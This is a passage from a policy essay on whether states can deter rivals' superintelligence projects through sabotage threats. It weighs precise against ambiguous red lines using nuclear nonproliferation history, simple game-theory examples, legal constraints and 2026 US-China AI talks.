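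A ceasefire agreement in June 2026 soon broke down. Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict': US-Iran Nuclear Talks Stall Over Uranium Enrichment Dispute* quotes Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi asking what the point of a deal would be if war resumed two months later. At the start of December, Trump said he was no longer looking for an agreement, according to India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran*, and the American naval blockade of Iran remained in place.

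Iran now has strong reason to believe American threats. But it was attacked twice during negotiations, so it has much less reason to believe that compliance would keep it safe. This is an extreme form of Pauly's assurance dilemma, and making threats more credible won't solve it.

The war with Iran also shows that a target without nuclear weapons can hurt its attacker badly. Iran blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis, and the Pentagon put the military cost of the war at $48.3 billion by November. The American aims also included regime change, so not all of this harm and spending came from the effort to stop a nuclear program.

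### What the systematic studies found

Individual cases can mislead, because people remember the attacks and forget the occasions when nothing happened. To correct for this, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Serious consideration included cases where a leader authorised an attack that did not happen or asked another government to help with one.

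They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two sides had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two had different foreign policy interests. The estimated coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same numbers. This confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the result would hold if the cases were coded differently.

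The study also found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers, which would make MAIM's threats more credible. In an earlier version of the study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) write that states will accept substantial costs if they see another country's nuclear weapons as a serious threat. Yet Fuhrmann's case histories include several governments that held back because of the costs. India feared condemnation if it bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and the United States worried about the military costs of attacking the Chinese and North Korean nuclear programs.

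Both findings could be correct. A government that feels threatened enough may attack despite the costs, while high costs still restrain governments that feel less threatened. But the statistics cover attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from them how a government behaves when the target could destroy its cities.

Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their results to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) and judged an attack less likely than the media implied, since neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. At that time they counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Osirak and Syria. Israel's attack came thirteen years later, after Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so it fits their theory fairly well. By the same reasoning, American and Chinese leaders would be unlikely to attack each other's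 AI projects after a long peace, as their armies last fought in Korea in the 1950s.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model uncertainty about a rival's progress in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, a state can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its rival could see every investment, the threat of preventive war would deter any shift that the rival would go to war to stop, and peace would hold. If the rival can't see them, the state may be tempted to build the weapon secretly and present it as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which turned up no active nuclear weapons program.

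They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to use it against rivals that aren't arming. The sabotage game shows part of the reason. If the chance that sabotage works rises from 50 to 80 percent, the r at which a government acts falls from 0.13 to 0.08, so it would attack a project it thought had a one in twelve chance of being dangerous. Better sabotage makes the threat more believable but also makes mistaken attacks more likely. Transparency, which MAIM's proponents recommend, is the remedy in both models.

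In *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller (2017) build on Schelling to ask how a state can advance its nuclear program while limiting the punishment. They identify four weaknesses it can exploit: a red line may be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. A red line against nuclear testing, for instance, is clear and visible, but a state can build a bomb without testing it. In 1968 Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that an untested and unannounced device would not count as "introducing" nuclear weapons, which Israel had promised not to do.

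A red line drawn at the pursuit of nuclear weapons is imprecise. Two standard data sets differ on whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt, Taiwan and Yugoslavia ever pursued them or only explored the idea, even though scholars had decades and archives to work with. A red line at intelligence recursion would be imprecise too, and outsiders would also find it hard to verify whether a project had crossed it. A limit on the number of chips in a data centre would be easier to check, but it would be arbitrary, since nothing special happens at any particular number, and a developer with better algorithms could get around it.

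### Where the analogy breaks down

Israel could stop Osirak because Iraq had concentrated its program in one place that Israel knew about and depended on foreign suppliers. Fuhrmann and Kreps pointed out in 2012 that none of this was true of Iran. AI projects have only some of these weaknesses. Large data centres are easy to find, but there are many of them. China still depends on foreign technology for the best chips, so an American campaign against its supplies might work better than a Chinese campaign against American supplies.

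AI projects are also mostly commercial, but states have attacked officially civilian projects before. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under IAEA safeguards, and during the Iran–Iraq War Iraq repeatedly bombed a nuclear power plant that West German companies had been building at Bushehr. Very few people depended on either, whereas an attack on a major data centre would interrupt services to hospitals, banks and foreign customers.

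A bigger difference is that Netanyahu could draw his line because uranium enrichment has units and inspectors were measuring it. AI research has no comparable scale, so the best evidence that a precise red line deters comes from conditions that don't yet exist for AI.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Statistical work on military disputes has found that a state's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to having a nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one, though not below the risk faced by states that never tried. A target in a contest over superintelligence would have that protection from the start. Some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona during the 1991 war, but no nuclear power has carried out a preventive attack on another's nuclear program. This could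 mean that such threats aren't credible or that no government has yet felt threatened enough, and the record can't settle which.

India and Pakistan offer a closer parallel than Osirak, although neither had a deployed arsenal at the time. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute, and Pakistani officials considered striking Indian plants in return. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January. The agreement has lasted through several crises. It resembles the promise Mazarr recommends for AI, except that it left both countries free to build nuclear weapons, and both did.

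The Soviet Union came nearest to threatening an attack on a nuclear-armed state's program. In 1969, after border clashes with China, a Soviet official in Washington asked an American diplomat how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities, and a journalist with ties to the KGB hinted at one in a London newspaper. Moscow made no formal threat and could have disowned both men. Chinese leaders, who by then had a few nuclear weapons, took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing, put their forces on alert, and agree to border talks they had resisted. China kept its nuclear program, and the Soviets did not attack it.

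## Does keeping discretion make the threat incredible?

The Soviet hints of 1969 alarmed Chinese leaders even though Moscow had promised nothing. So a government can frighten a rival while keeping its freedom to do nothing. The dispute over MAIM is about how much of that freedom a deterrer can keep, and whether it must announce beforehand which acts will bring a response.

### The case for ambiguity

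Hendrycks and Khoja call it "categorically false" that deterrence requires highly precise red lines set in advance. They see such lines as one way to shape a rival's sense of risk, along with strategic ambiguity and continuing talks. Their main example is American policy on cyberattacks. American generals have indicated that they would answer a destructive enough attack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but they have never specified how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested this threat by taking down the American power grid.

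That restraint may have other causes, but the threat probably helps. Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and Ukraine had no comparable threat to make. But the threat has not kept intruders out. In February 2024 American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had established themselves in the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, apparently to be ready to disrupt them in a conflict. The generals' vague warning may therefore have deterred the catastrophe but not the preparations for it, and a government worried about superintelligence needs to stop the preparations.

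Hendrycks and Khoja also note that laws use loose words such as "reasonable" and still govern conduct. But a court can decide afterwards what was reasonable, and both parties have to accept its ruling. The United States and China have no court to decide whether a laboratory's research was fully autonomous, so each would rely on its own judgment.

Delaney compares MAIM to NATO's handling of Russian aircraft. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before an ally shoots it down, yet he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it knew that its incursions would go unpunished. He is surely right, but this only shows that ambiguity is better than a promise to do nothing. In September 2025 allied aircraft shot down Russian drones over Poland, and nine days later allied pilots only escorted three Russian fighters out of Estonian airspace. Russia has still entered allied airspace,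 though it has been cautious about what it does there.

A threat can deter a target that is unsure whether the deterrer will respond. In the earlier example, the target gains 20 if it races and nobody stops it, loses 5 if sabotage works, which happens half the time, and could gain 12 on a slower path. If it thinks the deterrer will respond with probability b, racing gains it an expected 20 − 12.5 × b. It prefers the slower path once b exceeds 64 percent, so a president who keeps his options open can deter it if it thinks he is more likely than that to act.

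### Salami tactics

Ambiguity is harder to defend when a rival can test it in small steps. Delaney describes how the United States might do this by slowly adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs, so that no single step would prompt China to intervene.

Suppose a project reaches its goal in ten steps. The target gains 2 from each step the deterrer lets pass. If a step brings a response, the target loses 10 and can advance no further. The target will take the next step as long as it thinks the chance of a response is below one in six.

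| What the target believes | Steps it takes | Chance of a response, as the target sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The line is at step 3 | 2 | 0% |
| The line is at step 8 | 7 | 0% |
| The line is hidden and equally likely to be at any step | 4 | 40% |
| As above, but with an even chance that there is no line | 10 | 50% |

If the line is announced precisely, the target can advance right up to it. With a hidden line, the first step carries a 10 percent risk of a response, and the risk rises with each step that draws none, because fewer places remain where the line could be. By the fifth step the risk is one in six, so the target gains nothing by taking it and stops after four. The hidden line therefore restrains this target more than a line announced at step 8 would, but it has a 40 percent chance of causing a confrontation that the announced line would have avoided.

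If the target suspects that no line exists, each step that draws no response is further evidence of a bluff. If it initially puts the chance of a bluff at 50 percent, the risk of the next step never rises above about 9 percent, and it takes all ten steps. It does the same whenever its initial estimate is above one in three. In this example, the deterrer can keep the location of the line secret, but the threat fails if the target has enough doubt that a line exists.

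MIRI explains why AI research lends itself to small steps. A developer that trains a better programming model probably also gets one that is better at AI research, even unintentionally. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, for instance, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A company could gradually cross a line set at intelligence recursion without anyone in its government deciding that it should.

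Permitted and forbidden uses are also close together. MIRI warns that a state might quickly turn systems that write ordinary software into a cyberweapon capable of disabling a nuclear arsenal. The speed of such a change counts against discretion, because deliberation takes time. Delaney suggests that governments prepare contingency plans to give leaders better options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's project. Such plans would shorten the delay without obliging anyone to use them.

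Discretion may help with MIRI's objection that using threats to obtain transparency is circular. The objection is strongest against a government that has promised to wait for proof. A government that keeps its discretion can let rivals know that it is more likely to attack what it can't see. A target on the slower path loses 8.5 on average if it is attacked. If admitting inspectors cuts its chance of being attacked from 30 percent to 5 percent, it gains about 2.1 by doing so. But the deterrer would then be threatening projects that may be harmless, and only a fairly suspicious government would want to carry out the threat. MIRI adds that anyone who obtained transparency by coercion would have to scrutinise it very carefully.

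### Ambiguity over Taiwan

American policy on Taiwan is probably the best-known example of deliberate ambiguity in practice. In the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, Congress declared that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force would be "of grave concern to the United States", and left the president and Congress to determine the response. In 1995, Chinese officials asked Joseph Nye, then a senior Pentagon official, what America would do in a crisis. He replied that neither side knew, because it would depend on the circumstances.

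The policy warns Beijing that the United States might fight and Taipei that the United States might not, especially if Taiwan provoked the war by declaring independence. In 2003 President George W. Bush publicly rebuked Taiwan's president for seeming ready to change the status quo.

China has not invaded and Taiwan has not declared independence, but ambiguity can't be the only reason, since China's armed forces lacked the means to invade for much of that time. Ambiguity also hasn't prevented pressure short of an invasion. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's ports in 1996, and President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups in response. China held large exercises around the island in August 2022 and increased its military flights into Taiwan's air defence zone from a few hundred in 2020 to about 3,000 in 2024.

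Scholars disagree about whether clarity would work better. Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that ambiguity was no longer enough to deter a stronger China and that Washington should say explicitly that it would respond to force. Critics worried that such a promise might provoke Beijing or embolden Taipei. In *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (2023), Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argued that threats to Beijing must come with assurances that Washington won't support Taiwan's independence. President Biden said four times that American forces would defend Taiwan, but his officials kept saying that policy hadn't changed. Many analysts think Chinese planners already assume that the United States would intervene. If so, the wording may matter less than the forces in the region.

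A rival can also try to bargain over an ambiguous commitment. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States had long used this wording, but Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, still counted the American stance on Taiwan among China's strategic gains.

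Taiwan is weak evidence that an ambiguous red line around research would deter a rival. Washington leaves open whether and how it would fight, but an invasion fleet would be easy to recognize. Under MAIM, the trigger itself would be vague. The Chinese flights around Taiwan are a better guide to how a rival would act under a vague trigger, since nobody has clearly promised to respond to them.

### Four separate choices

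A government that threatens sabotage has to decide whether it will respond at all, what will trigger the response, how severe it will be, and who will make the decision. It can settle any of these in advance and leave the others open, as governments have done before:

| Choice | Who settled it in advance | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to respond | China, in its Anti-Secession Law | When the conditions are met, and by what means |
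| The trigger | Obama, over Syria's chemical weapons | Whether he would strike |
| The severity | The parties to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, who agreed which UN sanctions would return | Whether any of them would invoke the clause |
| Who decides | Trump and Xi, who agreed in November 2026 that humans must | Nearly everything else |

In the ten-step example, the threat fails when the target doubts that any response will come, so a deterrer gains most by removing that doubt. But a government can't bind itself by promising to respond to some unspecified act, because no one could tell whether it had broken the promise. It has to name at least one visible act that will trigger a response, and can stay vague about others.

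A government can also leave open how severe its response would be. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that the American people would demand "the strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Secretary of State James Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the response might be nuclear, although Bush had already decided against using nuclear weapons. Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, but it did set Kuwait's oil wells on fire despite the warning.

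Scott Sagan drew a different lesson in *The Commitment Trap* (2000). He argued that a president who only hints at nuclear retaliation, to keep his freedom to choose, may still feel obliged to carry it out if the warning fails.

### Partial commitments

A government could guarantee a mild response to a visible act and keep discretion over harsher ones. Suppose it promises to cut off chip supplies to any state that refuses inspectors, and the cutoff has a 10 percent chance of stopping the project. The target in the earlier example chooses the slower path once it thinks the total chance of being stopped is above 32 percent. If harsher measures work half the time, the target will choose that path when it thinks the deterrer is more than about 49 percent likely to use them, compared with 64 percent without the guarantee.

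Mistakes at this level do the deterrer little harm. If it loses 0.2 by cutting off supplies and the chance that the project is dangerous is only 3 percent, keeping its promise leaves it about 0.11 worse off on average. It can also restore the supplies later.

A record of answering small violations would also make a bluff seem less likely. In the ten-step example, if such a record cut the target's estimate of the chance of a bluff from one in two to one in five, the target would stop after seven steps. This is an improvement, but the target would still take most of the steps.

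Private warnings let a government be specific without publicly staking its reputation. In September 2022, when many feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke publicly of "catastrophic consequences" and said that the United States had given Russia more detail in private. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, though nobody can say how much the warning contributed.

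Shuhei Kurizaki showed in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) that private threats can work because a leader who receives one can give way without public humiliation. If backing down in public lowers the value of the slower path to the target from 12 to 10, the deterrer has to persuade the target that a response is 80 percent likely instead of 64 percent. But a private warning commits the deterrer less, because voters never hear it.

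Governments can also agree on a joint rule for deciding. Under the 2015 Iran deal, any participant could complain of serious non-compliance, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto, which usually blocks sanctions, would therefore bring them back. Britain, France and Germany invoked the clause in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the next month, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could similarly let any signatory trigger a fixed list of penalties. Manheim's agreement to punish defectors would settle less, since it states a principle without requiring any new mechanism.

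With Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, a deterrer can still decide whether to act, because it has to give up control only over the outcome. Using the losses in the earlier example, if an open attack on a data centre carried a 5 percent risk of war, the target would choose the slower path once it thought the attack was 35 percent likely.

One source of such risk, according to Delaney, is that China apparently can't hit the United States with a long-range missile in a way that Washington would know was non-nuclear. Even a conventional strike on a data centre might therefore look like a nuclear attack. That would frighten Washington, but Delaney thinks it might also make Beijing especially reluctant to strike.

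### What the law allows

Governments also have legal reasons to keep their pledges loose. The UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. The Charter's two exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action authorised by the Security Council. An AI research project isn't an armed attack, and the Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The United States and China could each veto any resolution authorising force against themselves.

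A treaty limiting AI would make milder responses easier to justify, because the other parties could answer a breach with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that stop short of force. Lawyers disagree about whether quiet interference in another country's computers is itself illegal. Unless norms change, a public promise to bomb a data centre would be hard to defend legally, while a general statement that a government will protect its vital interests would not.

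American law also limits what a president can promise. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress hasn't approved. Presidents have ordered short attacks without asking Congress, including the strikes on Iran in June 2025, so these rules make it harder to promise a long war than to promise a single strike. A president's pledge doesn't bind his successor either.

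Under American law, covert action requires a written presidential finding and notice to Congress. In 2018, Congress exempted clandestine military operations in cyberspace from this procedure by classing them as traditional military activity. Clandestine cyber sabotage is therefore legally the easiest response for the United States to delegate in advance.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

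By December 2026 neither government had publicly adopted a doctrine of sabotaging a rival's superintelligence project or named a red line for such a project. American policy was to win the race. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to Trump, quotes a November 2025 executive order that describes a race for global technological dominance and compares the task to the Manhattan Project. Rivals who accepted MAIM's reasoning could take this as a warning sign.

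The most explicit talk of sabotage came from outside the government. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on what the United States should do if China seemed likely to reach artificial general intelligence first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, his options included infiltration and cyberattack, which he thought might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and missiles and bombs, which he called the most dangerous. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state press, compared this to terrorism and said that "China will not let this fantasy succeed", but did not say what China would do. Neither publication expressed government policy.

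The two governments' own statements were about avoiding accidents. On 25 September, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that Beijing wrote "AI" where Washington wrote "super intelligence". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two governments had not agreed to discuss superintelligence in MAIM's sense.

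In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes his speech.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but did not discuss what superintelligence means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that both sides had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This agreement goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and seems to rule out automatic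 missile strikes on data centres, but quiet sabotage of a training run probably doesn't count as a major military operation.

The new channel could also carry private warnings about each other's projects. But in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary, Lee and Hedlin argue that companies don't give either government the information it would need. A government that doesn't know one of its own companies has crossed a line can do little with a warning about it. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the voluntary accord that the leading companies signed at the White House in September doesn't require reports to regulators. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several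 bodies share oversight.

Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips, which could serve as a mild first response. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. But it was not punishing China for crossing a stated line. Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so Beijing had little reason to think that holding back from superintelligence would get the restrictions lifted.
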